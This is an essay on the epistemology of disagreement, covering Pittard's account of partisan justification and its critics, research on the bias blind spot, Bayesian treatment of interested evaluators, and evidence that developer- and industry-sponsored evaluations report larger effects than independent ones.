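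Mary, the believer in Pittard's example of five religions, has also really seen something. But Bogardus and Burton note that, on Pittard's description, insight has a characteristic feel and can mislead, and people can be wrong about whether they are having an insight. Insight therefore seems open to illusion, as eyesight and memory are. If Beth's report cancels what the man saw, the sincere convictions of the other four religious groups should cancel what Mary sees, and her credence would then fall to 0.2, not 0.6.

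Pittard distinguishes between the two restaurant cases by asking whether the diner's good reasoning is still "cognitively discernible" to him. Pittard thinks it is discernible when the friend announces an impossible share of $450, but not when she announces $45. Bogardus and Burton argue that "cognitively discernible" has two possible meanings and that neither suits Pittard's purpose.

It might mean that the diner can find the reasoning by introspection. In that case, they say, the diner who correctly reached $43 can discern his reasoning in the ordinary case too, so he could stand firm against $45, which Pittard agrees he shouldn't do. It might instead mean that the diner can be certain his insight is genuine. He would then have to concede in the ordinary case but not in the $450 case, as Pittard wants. But Mary isn't certain of hers, so she would have to concede as well.

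Pittard can answer the first half of this argument by pointing out that people soon forget the steps of mental arithmetic. A diner splitting a bill of $178 may remember that the total with the tip was $213.60, but he can tell by introspection only that he did some reasoning, not that the earlier steps were right. Pittard can therefore use the first meaning and still say that this diner should concede.

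By contrast, Pittard's account seems to allow a diner who goes through the steps again slowly, keeping all of them in view, to favour his own answer, which isn't obviously a mistake. Many people think that someone who has carefully checked a sum may stay confident, although Christensen explains this with reasons that do not depend on the dispute.

Eyesight and argument also differ in a way that doesn't depend on certainty. If a third person could have both the man's view of the finish and Beth's, she would have one impression of A in front and another of B in front, and no reason to prefer either. If she instead considered both Sierra's argument and Arjun's, she might see that only one was sound, even if Sierra and Arjun were equally confident.

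This is a good defence of Sierra, but it may not cover Mary. If Mary has noticed that some consideration supports her religion, an outsider might come to see this too. But, as Matheson's review explains, Pittard also thinks that how plausible a person finds Christianity, for example, depends partly on how beautiful and excellent she finds the life of Jesus. Someone who had the corresponding experiences of all five religions might find each one beautiful. She would then be in much the same position as the person with two views of the race.

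### Whether partisan justification requires certainty

Bogardus and Burton tentatively conclude that only direct and certain access to the truth can break the symmetry between peers. The man whose friend says $450 has such access, but they expect few disputes to be like his. As religious believers, they would have preferred Pittard to be right.

Pittard (2023), in *Rational Insight and Partisan Justification*, replies that requiring certainty leads to implausibly different verdicts on nearly identical cases. Suppose that an insight makes one woman certain of a claim and gives another a credence of 0.999. Each then learns that a peer rejects the claim, and each of the four people is right about such claims 90% of the time. If partisan justification requires certainty, the first woman may remain certain. The second must set her insight aside and rely only on her track record, which is no better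 than her peer's, so her credence falls to 0.5 and the gap between the two women grows from 0.001 to 0.5.

By contrast, if the second woman is allowed to start from 0.999, her confidence falls only to about 0.991 under Bayes' theorem. This seems much more reasonable, especially since people can rarely tell whether they are completely certain or only 99.9% sure.

A defender of the certainty requirement could answer that Pittard's account has a sharp boundary too. Suppose two students follow what seems to be the same proof, but the second overlooks a small gap in it. Only the first has insight into its soundness, although both feel equally sure. Pittard can reduce this difference by saying that insight comes in degrees and that the second student still has some insight into most of the steps, but he can't remove the difference if only one of them is entitled to favour the conclusion.

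Bogardus and Burton also consider a more gradual rule, which lets people favour their own views to the degree that they can tell their insight is genuine. This would avoid the jump from 0.5 to certainty. They reject it because people can also see the end of a race more or less clearly, and Pittard gives the man at the races no credit for a moderately clear view. Pittard's reply is therefore a strong objection to requiring certainty, but it doesn't by itself explain why moderate insight should count when moderately clear eyesight doesn't.

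### Pain, perception and insight

Letting perception provide partisan justification too would remove that difference. Thurow (2023), in *Explaining Rationalist Weak Conciliationism*, argues that it is hard to explain why only insight can provide this justification while also holding that a wide range of beliefs, including religious ones, can have it. If insight is special because it brings certainty, few religious beliefs will qualify, but if fallible insight is enough, it is hard to see why fallible perception isn't.

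According to Pittard, Thurow suggests that perceptual evidence can provide partisan justification without supporting any rational insight. Pittard replies that insight plays a crucial role when perceptual beliefs have such justification.

In Bogardus's example, two people with connected brains have the same sensation. The woman, who feels as though she has stepped in a bear trap, needn't give equal weight to the man's denial that this is pain. She is better placed to judge because she recognises the sensation as pain and he does not. The sensation alone gives her no advantage, since they both have it. If recognising pain is a kind of insight, the example supports Pittard, although it seemed at first to support Thurow.

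The same idea explains the horse race. The man and Beth both understand that a horse that appears to be in front probably is. They disagree because the finish looked different to each of them, so neither has an insight that the other lacks. This answers Bogardus and Burton better than the complaint about sudden jumps does, because it gives a reason to treat the race differently from Sierra's dispute with Arjun.

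But Pittard has to be careful how widely he applies the word "insight". He describes rational insight as a priori, and it isn't clear that recognising a pain is a priori. If every correct recognition counted as an insight, the claim that only insight provides partisan justification would rule out very little. Thurow could then renew his challenge by asking which recognitions count, and Pittard would need an answer that included Mary's but not those of people who had merely looked carefully.

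### Believers who have never compared their views

Kvanvig (2022), in *Pittard on Religious Disagreement*, questions how Pittard rules out rival accounts of partisan justification. He also suggests a way Pittard had not identified to reject premise 3 of the master argument, the premise that a believer has no reason to think her own way of forming beliefs is better than other people's. Kvanvig also objects that Pittard's account applies only to highly reflective people, and Pittard responds to this objection.

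Benton reports that insight is supposed to help give a believer an overall reason to think her outlook is rationally stronger than her critics'. But a woman who has prayed every day since childhood may never have compared her beliefs with a Buddhist's.

Pittard answers that the debate about disagreement is mainly about a kind of justification that doesn't depend on how reflective a person actually is. Matheson's distinction between having good reason to believe something and forming the belief well may help here. A juror, for example, might hear an alibi that clears the defendant but believe he is innocent only because he has a kind face. She has good reason to believe it, but her belief isn't based on that reason. Matheson thinks disagreement raises the question of what people have good reason to believe. In that sense, the woman who prays could have a good reason to trust her outlook without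 ever having thought about it.

This answers the objection if she already has the insight but has never examined it. Counting everything she could come to see with enough reflection would not help Pittard, because Arjun could presumably come to see that Sierra is right, and he would then already have the same justification for her answer as she has.

### When impartiality is no easier

Even if people often can't tell a real insight from a false one, Pittard (2021) argues in *Rationalist Resistance to Disagreement-Motivated Religious Skepticism* that impartiality isn't a workable alternative in religion, because people can't cleanly separate the disputed questions from the question of who is qualified to judge them. Some Buddhists, for example, hold that a person must see through the illusion of the self to become enlightened (Pope takes this example from Pittard's book). If they are right,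 someone who firmly believes in a lasting self is poorly placed to judge their religion, but if they are wrong, he may be as well placed as they are. Anyone who wants to give equal weight to all qualified judges therefore has to decide first whether he is one of them.

This is a serious difficulty for strict impartiality, but it doesn't help anyone recognise a real insight. A person who can't find a neutral list of qualified judges or a way to test her own conviction might just have to be very unsure. She could also follow Christensen's weaker principle, under which she would concede only as far as she has independent reason to trust her critics.

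The violinist's mother can't use this difficulty to defend her belief, because she and her friend largely agree about who can judge violin playing. But she may be able to point to her reasons, as Sierra does. If she thinks her son shapes a slow phrase better than anyone else in the school, she can play her friend recordings of several pupils and say what to listen for, and her friend might then hear it too. If the mother can say only that his playing is obviously the best, she has no good answer to Matheson, and her friend's opposite impression should count for about as much as her own.

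## What a stake in the answer does to the evidence

If the two women were equally reliable judges, the mother's impression that her son plays best and her friend's opposite impression would cancel out. But the mother wants her son to get the chair, and we can suppose that her friend doesn't mind who gets it. Like the detective's sleepless night, the mother's wish is higher-order evidence that her judgement may be unreliable.

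A well-rested officer could ignore the detective's record. Similarly, the mother has to correct her own judgement for what she wants. Everyone at the school may know what that is, but other people have to allow for it only when they rely on her word.

The mother still faces this problem if she rejects Independence. Pittard would let her use reasons that her friend disputes, but both women can agree that parents tend to overrate their children. The mother therefore has a neutral reason to distrust her own judgment, and any insight she has into her son's playing must be strong enough to outweigh that reason.

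### Errors that run in one direction

Tiredness might lead the detective to suspect any innocent man, whereas a parent's mistakes mostly favour the child. Kelly (2022), in *Bias*, uses this feature to define objectionable bias as a systematic departure from a norm. A referee who favours one team is biased, while one whose bad calls are random is only incompetent. The book's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that a person who always makes the same mistake in long division also departs systematically from a norm, and nobody would call her biased. That may be a good objection to the definition, but a stake still tends to produce errors in a predictable direction, so people can work out which of an interested party's verdicts to distrust.

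A stake in the answer makes someone's assessment less trustworthy when they gain from one answer being accepted and lose little if it is false. Joshi's *Debunking Creedal Beliefs* describes political opinions of this kind. Holding a false one does a voter almost no harm, but other people notice which one she holds. By contrast, a pilot working out how much fuel she has left has a great deal to lose from an error in either direction, so she has good reason to check her sums. Similarly, a mother judging her son's playing would have more reason to be careful if he had to play a difficult solo in public the next day.

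Knowledge doesn't necessarily protect against bias. Joshi cites recent research suggesting that political knowledge makes partisans' biased reasoning worse. One plausible explanation is that people who know more can find more objections to evidence they dislike. A stake in the answer could thus leave a leading researcher worse placed than an informed bystander, because she may use much of her greater ability to defend the answer she wants.

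### Experiments on the bias blind spot

*The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002) reports an experiment that assigned stakes at random, which helps isolate their effect. Twenty pairs of Stanford students took what they believed was a test of social intelligence, matching eighteen photographs with written self-descriptions. The experimenter then told one student in each pair, chosen at random, that he or she had scored 14, better than most Stanford students, and told the other that he or she had scored 6, worse than most. Both then rated the test's validity from 1 to 7.

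In fifteen of the twenty pairs, the student with the high score thought the test was more valid. In those pairs, the high scorers' ratings averaged 4.53 and the low scorers' averaged 2.13. These averages exaggerate the effect, because they leave out the five pairs that didn't show it. But if the scores had made no difference, the chance of at least fifteen pairs coming out this way would have been only about one in fifty.

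The students weren't necessarily being irrational. Someone who has good reason to think she understands people well also has some reason to doubt a test that ranks her near the bottom, just as a traveller in Panama should doubt a thermometer that shows frost. But this defence works only for students who had good grounds for their high opinion of themselves, and many probably didn't. Neil Levy and Keith Stanovich debated whether it is irrational to favour evidence for one's own side in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective.

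Pronin and colleagues then described the bias to the students, showed them both scores and both ratings, and asked how much each score had influenced its accompanying rating. Across the fifteen pairs, students rated the influence on their partners at 4.30 out of 7 and the influence on themselves at 3.57. Most of this gap came from the high scorers, who gave their partners 5.00 and themselves 3.67. The low scorers gave their partners 3.60 and themselves 3.40. A second question, about a "self-protective" tendency, produced a smaller gap that could easily be due to chance.

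The researchers call this tendency to see bias in other people more readily than in oneself the bias blind spot. They also surveyed 24 Stanford students, who rated susceptibility to eight biases on a nine-point scale. The mean rating was 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American. Students at a selective university might in fact be less biased than the average American, so the next year 30 students compared themselves with their own classmates. They still rated themselves as less biased, at 5.05 against 5.85 for their classmates. A survey of 76 travellers at San Francisco airport gave similar results.

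People admitted to as much procrastination and fear of public speaking as anyone else, perhaps because these are hard to miss in oneself. The travellers likewise claimed an advantage only for biases that people seldom notice in themselves. Those biases were also mostly the embarrassing ones, so the survey can't fully separate ignorance from vanity. Vanity probably plays some part, since *Motivated bias blind spot* (Cruz and Mata, 2025) reports that how much bias people admit to depends on how desirable the bias is.

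In another of the 2002 studies, 79 of 91 students rated themselves better than the average Stanford student on qualities such as dependability and selfishness. The researchers then told them that 70 to 80% of people do this, and asked how an objective measure would rate them. Of the 79, only 24% thought it would be less flattering, while 63% thought it would match their own ratings and 13% thought they had been too modest. Some of the 79 were no doubt better than average, but surely not nearly all of them.

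These studies were small, and most of the participants were students at one university. Pronin (2006) later reviewed a wider body of evidence and described a broad and pervasive tendency, and *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022) cites research that found the same tendency in children. These findings suggest that an interested party's opinion of her own impartiality is poor evidence that she is impartial, though they don't show how biased any particular party is.

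### Why looking inward doesn't settle it

In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Ballantyne (2015) uses this research to explain why people miss their own biases. They judge other people by their behavior but judge themselves by introspection, which doesn't reveal most biases. A person who has tried hard to be fair will also remember the effort and may take it as a sign that she succeeded. Ballantyne reports that people still judge themselves and others differently even when they read or hear an account of the other person's thoughts and believe it.

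There may be exceptions. Perlmutter, Firestone and Phillips (2026), in *Introspecting visual biases*, report that people can detect some of the biases in their own vision. But those biases don't come from wanting anything to be true, so the result may not apply to a mother at a concert. Kelly, in *Some Surprising Truths about Bias*, makes the much stronger claim that introspection is bound to be an unreliable way of telling whether one is biased. In his later *In Defense of Bias* (2025), he acknowledges that the credibility of some of his claims depends on further empirical research.

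Ballantyne compares the problem with flying at high altitude, where lack of oxygen impairs people's reasoning without their noticing. In an early experiment, two scientists sat in a steel chamber while a pump removed the air. They had planned to stay for an hour, but onlookers let air back in when they saw that the scientists had turned blue and could hardly stand. One of the scientists wrote an indignant note that "some bastard has turned tap". A pilot who knows about this effect needs an oxygen detector before she can trust her fuel calculation, and rechecking the calculation isn't enough. Similarly, Ballantyne thinks a person who knows about the blind spot needs some reason other than introspection to think she has escaped it.

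### Three excuses

The mother might answer that all this is about people in general. Elga (2003), in *On overrating oneself... and knowing it*, considers this excuse for ignoring the evidence that people overrate themselves. He imagines a pilot who learns in mid-flight that altimeters tend to read too high. The pilot would be foolish to dismiss this as only a statistic about altimeters in general, and he should lower his estimate of his altitude.

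Different standards are another excuse for high self-ratings, and Elga accepts that they explain some of the results. A cautious driver thinks good driving is safe driving, a fast one thinks it is decisive driving, and each may be right by their own standard. But people also overestimate how fast they will recover from an illness, where there is only one standard. The choice of standard can also be biased. If the mother thinks that expression matters more than accuracy, she should ask whether she thought so before her son turned out to be an expressive player who misses notes.

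Elga rejects the remaining excuse, that the people in the studies were not like oneself. He replies that researchers have found similar illusions in many groups, including managers and college professors, and that 94% of the professors say their work is above average. He suspects philosophers are especially vulnerable, because people are particularly prone to think they have reached their views by weighing the evidence objectively.

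Elga found that accepting all this made little difference to him. He could lower his opinion of himself while thinking about the research, but his old opinion returned as soon as he had to make dinner or write a paper. His friend Daria had earlier shocked him by agreeing that she had strong evidence against astrology but still believing in it because it made her happy. Elga concludes that he is a little more reasonable than Daria, since he corrects his opinion whenever he thinks about it. That is a fair defence of his rationality, but an interested party who corrects her judgement only on reflection will still make most of her decisions without the correction.

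Trying harder may not help much either. Psychologists recommend arguing against one's first judgement, but Ballantyne reports their warning that this can leave people more convinced than before. He points instead to the deans and journal editors who withdraw from decisions in which they have an interest. Withdrawing settles who should decide, but to work out what to believe, the mother still needs some idea of how much weight her impression deserves.

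### What a feeling of insight is worth

A calculation with invented figures gives a rough idea. Suppose that people who have a genuine insight feel that they have one 95% of the time. People who lack the insight and have no stake in the question get the same feeling 20% of the time. People who lack the insight but badly want the answer to be true get it 70% of the time. If a person starts with a credence of 0.5 that she has an insight, and then has the feeling, Bayes' theorem gives:

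credence that she has an insight = 0.95 / (0.95 + *f*)

Here *f* is how often the feeling comes without the insight. Her credence rises to 0.83 when she has no stake and *f* is 0.20, but only to 0.58 when she has a stake and *f* is 0.70. The stake makes the feeling without the insight more common, so the feeling is weaker evidence of insight, even though genuine insight feels the same and happens no less often.

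Even when she has a stake in the answer, she learns something if her argument doesn't strike her as convincing. Her credence should fall to 0.14, compared with 0.06 if she had no stake. An interested party who can't quite convince herself should therefore take her doubts seriously.

Now suppose that she disagrees with a critic who has no stake, that exactly one of them has the insight, and that each was equally likely to have it. Both feel that they have it. If the insight is hers, the chance that both would feel this is 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19. If it is his, the chance is 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665. Her credence that the insight is hers should be 0.19 / 0.855, or about 0.22. It would be 0.5 if neither of them had a stake, so her stake makes it more likely that the critic is the one with the insight.

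The philosopher Diego Machuca argues that people in real disputes seldom know enough about themselves or their opponents for personal information to give them reason to favour their own view. People usually know when they have a stake in the answer, but that information counts against their own judgment.

The calculation treats the feeling as her only evidence. Suppose instead that Sierra has bet a large sum that switching doors wins two times in three. The bet makes her feeling of insight weaker evidence, but her argument consists of three short cases, which she can check one at a time. A wish can make someone overlook a bad step, but this argument has few steps. The value of *f* is probably much lower for an argument like this than for an overall impression of a boy's playing, where nothing stops the mother from hearing what she hopes to hear.

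She might find out how high her own *f* is by ranking recordings without knowing who is playing. If she still puts her son first, she has evidence that her stake isn't producing her opinion. She will also have a reason her friend can accept, so she will hardly need partisan justification.

### Relying on an interested evaluator

Other people can't use the mother's impression directly, so they have to ask how often someone in her position is right. Suppose a buyer wants to know whether an old violin is genuine, and starts with a credence of 0.5 that it is. He can ask an appraiser who works for the dealer or an independent one. The figures in this example are also invented.

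| | Dealer's appraiser | Independent appraiser |
|---|---|---|
| Approves a genuine violin | 95% of the time | 90% of the time |
| Approves a fake | 60% of the time | 15% of the time |
| Buyer's credence after approval | 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) = 0.61 | 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.15) = 0.86 |
| Buyer's credence after rejection | 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40) = 0.11 | 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.85) = 0.11 |

Approval from the dealer's appraiser is weak evidence that a violin is genuine, because he approves most fakes too. His rejection is as strong as the independent appraiser's. He wants the violin to be genuine and rarely rejects one that is, so a violin he rejects usually has something wrong with it. A finding against a person's own interest can therefore be as strong as an independent one.

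But such findings are too rare to protect the buyer. The dealer's appraiser catches only 40% of the fakes, while the independent one catches 85%. A buyer who relied on the dealer's appraiser to warn him would end up buying most of the fakes he looked at.

If both appraisers examine the violin and make their mistakes independently, the buyer can combine their verdicts. When the dealer's appraiser approves and the independent one rejects, the buyer's credence should be 0.16, only slightly above the 0.11 he would have from the independent rejection alone. When the dealer's appraiser rejects and the independent one approves, it should be 0.43, so the interested appraiser's rejection outweighs the independent approval.

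Skill doesn't make up for the stake here. An amateur who approved 80% of genuine violins and 30% of fakes would miss far more genuine violins than the dealer's appraiser does. But his approval should raise the buyer's credence to 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the appraiser's.

Findings against interest are sometimes weak evidence. An appraiser anxious to look honest may start rejecting genuine violins. If he approves only 70% of genuine violins and 60% of fakes, his rejection lowers the buyer's credence that a violin is genuine only from 0.5 to 0.43. The buyer may also be mistaken about which finding serves the interested party. A dealer who hopes to buy a violin cheaply from its owner would be glad to have it called a fake.

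Honest experts can also mislead when an interested party chooses among them. Ballantyne gives the example of a juror who knows that a lawyer will look for experts who support her side. The juror may discount their evidence without thinking any of them is biased. Suppose the dealer consults five independent appraisers, each as good as the one in the table, and shows the buyer one favourable report. If the violin is a fake, there is still a 56% chance that at least one of the five will approve it. If the buyer knows how the dealer got the report, it should therefore raise his credence only to 0.64, little more than approval from the dealer's own appraiser would.

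### When the critics are biased too

Interested parties often reply that their critics are biased too. The mother may say that her friend is jealous. Ballantyne calls this reply debunking, and cites the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Robert Nozick, who talked at length about politics and never agreed. Putnam kept his opinions, at least partly because he decided that a complex of emotions and judgements prevented Nozick from seeing certain things.

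A person can come to accuse a critic of bias in several ways. The worst is to decide that the critic is wrong just because they disagree, and then to blame the supposed mistake on bias. A diner reasons in the same way if he dismisses someone else's answer of $45 because his own is $43.

An interested party has a stronger case for keeping her belief if the evidence is so strong that no well-informed person could fairly reject it. Van Inwagen says this about the clever and well-informed members of the Flat Earth Society, who have seen the photographs taken from space. But in most disputes people care about, neither side has evidence like that.

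Often the best grounds for discounting someone's opinion are a known source of bias. Ballantyne discusses a listener at a school music contest who discounts a father's opinion of his son's playing because of their relationship. She would lose this reason if she learned that the father was a professional contest judge with special training in avoiding favouritism. She should therefore have looked for something of that kind before dismissing his opinion, but people seldom do this when they disagree with someone.

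The philosopher Richard Fumerton thinks he knows himself better than many other academics know themselves and is therefore more neutral, so he can sometimes put their disagreement with him down to their biases. He admits that this may make him sound like a bit of a jerk. The blind-spot research damages this approach most, because most people would say the same about themselves whether or not it was true.

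People are also too quick to see bias in others. Ballantyne cites a study in which American and Canadian students who opposed the invasion of Iraq attributed more self-interest to the president than supporters did. He also cites research showing that people sometimes expect others to be more biased than they are.

Kelly uses his account of bias to explain why people accused of bias so often accuse their accusers of it. If bias is a systematic departure from the right standard, anyone who thinks she has the right answers will think that people who regularly reject those answers are biased. She will see their accusation against her as one more departure from that standard. When two sides accuse each other, an onlooker learns little beyond the fact that they disagree.

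Kelly nevertheless thinks that a person who really is unbiased is generally in a stronger position to resist the doubts that disagreement raises. Matheson (2024) disputes this in *Disagreement, Skepticism, and Begging the Question*, and Kelly (2024) defends it in *Bias Defended*. The book's reviewer offers a counterexample in which a man called Truenorth has an inner compass that he knows nothing about. Blindfolded and spun round, he points north correctly ten times in a row but is never told that he was right. The reviewer thinks it is no more rational for him to believe he is pointing north than it is for someone making a lucky guess. Kelly may well be right that unbiased people judge their critics better, but a mother who can't tell whether she is unbiased can't use this to defend herself.

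Showing that a critic is biased helps interested parties less than they tend to hope. Suppose the buyer learns that the appraiser who rejected the violin works for a rival dealer and is as strongly biased against it as the first dealer's appraiser is in its favour. The rival's appraiser approves 40% of genuine violins and only 5% of fakes. If the first appraiser approves and the rival's rejects, their verdicts cancel and the buyer's probability that the violin is genuine returns to 0.5. If the rejection turns out to carry no information, the buyer should ignore it and return to 0.61, the figure he had when he knew only that an interested party approved.

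An interested party may fairly answer a critic by pointing to the critic's bias if she has evidence of it from outside the dispute, has looked for anything that might offset it, and trusts her own judgment less for the same reason. If the friend's daughter wants the same orchestra chair, the mother may fairly say so. But since neither woman is then a reliable judge, the mother should want to know what the other violin teachers think.

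### Attacking the argument or the witness

People sometimes object that it is a fallacy to bring up a person's interests instead of answering what he says. They are right when he has offered an argument that others can check. If Sierra has bet on switching, the bet doesn't affect whether her three cases are sound, so Arjun would be wasting his time by mentioning it.

Ignoring a person's interest in the answer is a mistake when he has asked people to take his word. A dealer who simply says that a violin is genuine has offered his reliability as the evidence, so his interest is relevant to how much that evidence is worth. But the buyer would be committing a fallacy if he concluded from the dealer's interest that the violin was a fake. In the table, an interested appraiser's approval still raises the buyer's credence that the violin is genuine from 0.5 to 0.61.

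Some courts once gave too much weight to a witness's stake in the outcome. Ballantyne notes that in the nineteenth-century United States the law could bar defendants from testifying at their own trials because they were interested parties, and that Susan B. Anthony could not testify when she was charged with voting illegally. Such a rule excludes weak evidence that a jury could have discounted for itself.

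Many cases fall between an argument and a bare assertion. If the mother plays her friend recordings of several pupils, the friend can listen for herself and needn't trust the mother's ear. But the mother chose the recordings, and she may have picked her son's best evening and another boy's worst. To guard against this, the friend can ask for all the recordings or choose some herself.

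## Developers' evaluations of their own programmes compared with independent ones

Developers and independent evaluators have tested the same kinds of programme and product in crime prevention, education, psychiatry and medicine, so researchers can compare their results.

A developer that evaluates its own programme has a stake in the result, but it may also know better than anyone how to use the programme. If it gets better results than independent evaluators do, its tests may have been too lenient, or the independent evaluators may have used the programme badly.

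### How large the gap is

Criminologists' longest-running argument about developers' evaluations concerns programmes meant to stop people reoffending. In 2005 two researchers reviewed fifty meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Twelve had checked whether an evaluator's involvement in running a programme made a difference, and in eleven of those the involved evaluators reported larger effects, sometimes much larger. The researchers then pooled 300 randomized trials of programmes for individual offenders and again found that the evaluators with most influence over the treatment reported substantially larger effects. Olds (2009), in *In Support of Disciplined Passion*, summarizes the finding as large effects on reoffending when developers tested the programmes and none when independent evaluators did.

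Being involved in a programme is slightly different from having a stake in its results. An evaluator who trains the staff and follows up missed sessions may have nothing to gain from a good result, and one who takes no part in running the programme may still badly want it to succeed.

Studies of school programmes come closer to isolating the effect of a developer's stake. In *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020) used data from the What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews education research for the US government. They counted a study as the developer's if the developer carried it out or paid for it. Within the same programme, developers' studies found effects 1.7 times as large as independent ones, after the researchers controlled for other features of the studies. Because this compares each programme with itself,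 developers having better programmes can't explain the difference.

In *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?*, Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013) reviewed 83 studies, covering 30,165 people, of nine tools that clinicians and prison staff use to judge how likely someone is to be violent or to reoffend. They measured accuracy by the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a tool flags someone who goes on to offend, divided by the odds that it flags someone who doesn't. The ratio was 6.22 when a designer of the tool was an author of the study and 3.08 otherwise. If a tool flags half of the people who don't go on to offend, a ratio of 6.22 means that it flags about 86% of those who do, and a ratio of 3.08 means that it flags about 75%.

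This result is less certain than it looks. Only 12 of the 104 samples came from designers. In the main comparison, the reviewers counted people at moderate risk as flagged. When they grouped those people with the low-risk people instead, they found no clear difference between designers and outsiders.

Medicine has by far the most data. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review last updated in 2017, combines 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked, so if 50 in every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 in every 100 sponsored ones would. They were also 1.34 times as likely to reach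 a favourable overall conclusion. The review provides very little evidence about harms, because its estimate came from four papers and had a huge margin of error.

More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials funded wholly or partly by industry. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those funded by industry alone and in about 80% of those with mixed funding. Both groups took industry money, so these figures don't compare developers with independent evaluators, and highly cited trials may be unusually successful.

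### The cynical explanation and the high-fidelity one

Eisner (2009), in *No Effects in Independent Prevention Trials*, concluded that criminologists could not rule out conflicts of interest as the cause of the gap between developers' and independent evaluations in their field. If conflicts of interest do bias the results, nobody can tell how well a programme works without knowing how large the bias is. Eisner adds that funding may go to the most biased areas of research, and that new researchers will have a reason to adopt the same practices.

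In *Testing for Analysts' Bias in Crime Prevention Experiments*, one of the replies to Eisner in the same journal, Sherman and Strang (2009) set out the two explanations he considers for developers' better results. On the cynical view, developers analyse their data in ways that favour success. This bias may be unintentional, and it may also enter through the design of a trial or the choice of what to report. On the high-fidelity view, developers get better results because they make sure staff deliver the programme properly.

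Sherman and Strang point out that cause and effect could also be reversed, because developers may choose to work where they can already see that the local police or schools are competent. The programme would then do better in the developers' trials even if they neither biased the analysis nor improved the delivery.

The size of the gap doesn't show which explanation is right, because either could produce a large one. Researchers often measure an effect by dividing the difference between two groups' averages by the spread of individual scores. Suppose a programme's true effect, measured this way, is 0.10, and the results of honest trials vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the developer publishes only the half of its trials with the highest results, the published effects will average about 0.18, which is 1.8 times the true effect, even though every report gives its data correctly.

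Good delivery can matter as much. Olds cites a review of over 500 studies of prevention programmes, which concluded that good implementation makes effects two to three times larger. But this compares well-run programmes with badly run ones, and outsiders don't run everything badly. Suppose that developers always deliver a programme well, that outsiders deliver it badly in a fraction *b* of cases, and that good delivery multiplies the effect by *k*. Then:

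outsiders' average effect / developers' average effect = 1 − *b*(1 − 1/*k*)

For differences in delivery alone to produce the gap in education, where the developers' effects were 1.7 times as large, *b* would have to be about 0.8 if *k* is 2 and about 0.6 if *k* is 3. Outsiders would have to deliver the programme badly most of the time while developers never did. That is possible, and a figure from prevention research may not carry over to reading lessons, but it seems unlikely.

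The two explanations do make different predictions about where the gap should appear.

| Where to look | If makers' tests are biased | If makers deliver the product better |
|---|---|---|
| Products that take little skill to deliver, such as pills | The gap remains | The gap mostly disappears |
| Independent trials that measured delivery | Good delivery need not bring results like the makers' | Results approach the makers' where delivery was good |
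| Trials with a plan fixed in advance and all results published | The gap shrinks | The gap remains |

A later meta-analysis of 42 studies of policing strategies found no larger effects where evaluators had helped to design the strategy, monitor it or fix problems with it. The researchers took this as evidence against the cynical view. But it is equally evidence against the high-fidelity view, which also predicts larger effects when evaluators help to run a strategy, so it doesn't help to decide between the two.

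### Pills

A pill contains the same drug whoever pays for the trial, so drug trials can show whether a gap between sponsored and independent results remains when delivery can differ little. Andreas Lundh, who led the Cochrane review, described one sign of such a gap in UCSF's *Industry Funding Changes Study Results, Research Shows* (2012), which covered the review's previous edition. When a sponsored study compared two drugs head to head, the sponsor's own drug most often came out ahead.

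Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, tested this more strictly, using psychiatric trials in which the same drugs had been tested against each other several times under different sponsors. A drug looked substantially more effective when its manufacturer funded the trial. Drug Discovery News' *Sponsorship effect* gives the difference as 49%, in trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics from 1979 to 2015.

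For example, ScienceBlog reports that the antidepressant Effexor beat its rival Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by Effexor's maker, Wyeth, but in only one of the three with other funding. Three trials are very few, and if funding made no difference, randomly reshuffling these 17 results would favour Wyeth's trials at least this strongly about 12% of the time. The case against the sponsors is based on the whole set, which began with 509 published trials.

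A manufacturer might reply that it knows the right dose of its own drug, or the right patients for it. This would be the high-fidelity explanation applied to drugs, but Oostrom found that the observable differences between the trials did not account for the gap. Trials can also differ in unrecorded ways, so this finding doesn't entirely rule out the manufacturer's explanation, but the manufacturer would need some evidence for it.

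A double-blind trial, in which neither patients nor doctors are told who is getting what, may still favour the sponsor's drug. A researcher writing in ProMarket found that the sponsor's advantage is larger for drugs with distinctive side effects, and concluded that doctors who can guess which drug a patient is taking lean towards the sponsor's. This would help to explain why the sponsored studies in the Cochrane review favoured the sponsors even though they did no worse than others on the standard checks for bias, and more of them reported satisfactory blinding.

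The Cochrane review also found that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies. Readers can correct for that part of the problem by ignoring the conclusions and reading the data.

### When somebody measured the delivery

The cynical view is easy to defend for pills. The high-fidelity view is more plausible for crime prevention, much of which depends on what a teacher or police officer does. Two of the four programmes that Eisner used as examples had opposite results.

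Reconnecting Youth brings together students at high risk of drug use. Olds, who opposes the cynical view, calls the developers' original study fundamentally flawed. It wasn't properly randomized, and many more students refused to join the programme group than the comparison group, which may have left the programme group with more willing students. Independent evaluators later found that the programme increased harmful behaviour. The harm grew as staff followed the programme more faithfully, so a developer could not explain it by blaming the outsiders for poor delivery. Olds mentions evidence that putting high-risk young people together in groups can make their behaviour worse.

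Project ALERT is a school programme against drug use. In the original trials, teachers delivered it and fewer children started using cigarettes and marijuana. An independent team had outside adults deliver it, some of them together with teenagers, and found no effect. But the same team later reported that ALERT did reduce cigarette and marijuana use in groups whose leaders were more conscientious, sociable and confident. Eisner's article left out this second paper. The paper is decent evidence for the high-fidelity view, particularly because it came from outsiders rather than the developers. However, the team already knew the overall result by then, and anyone who compares enough traits of enough leaders will find some that go with better outcomes by chance.

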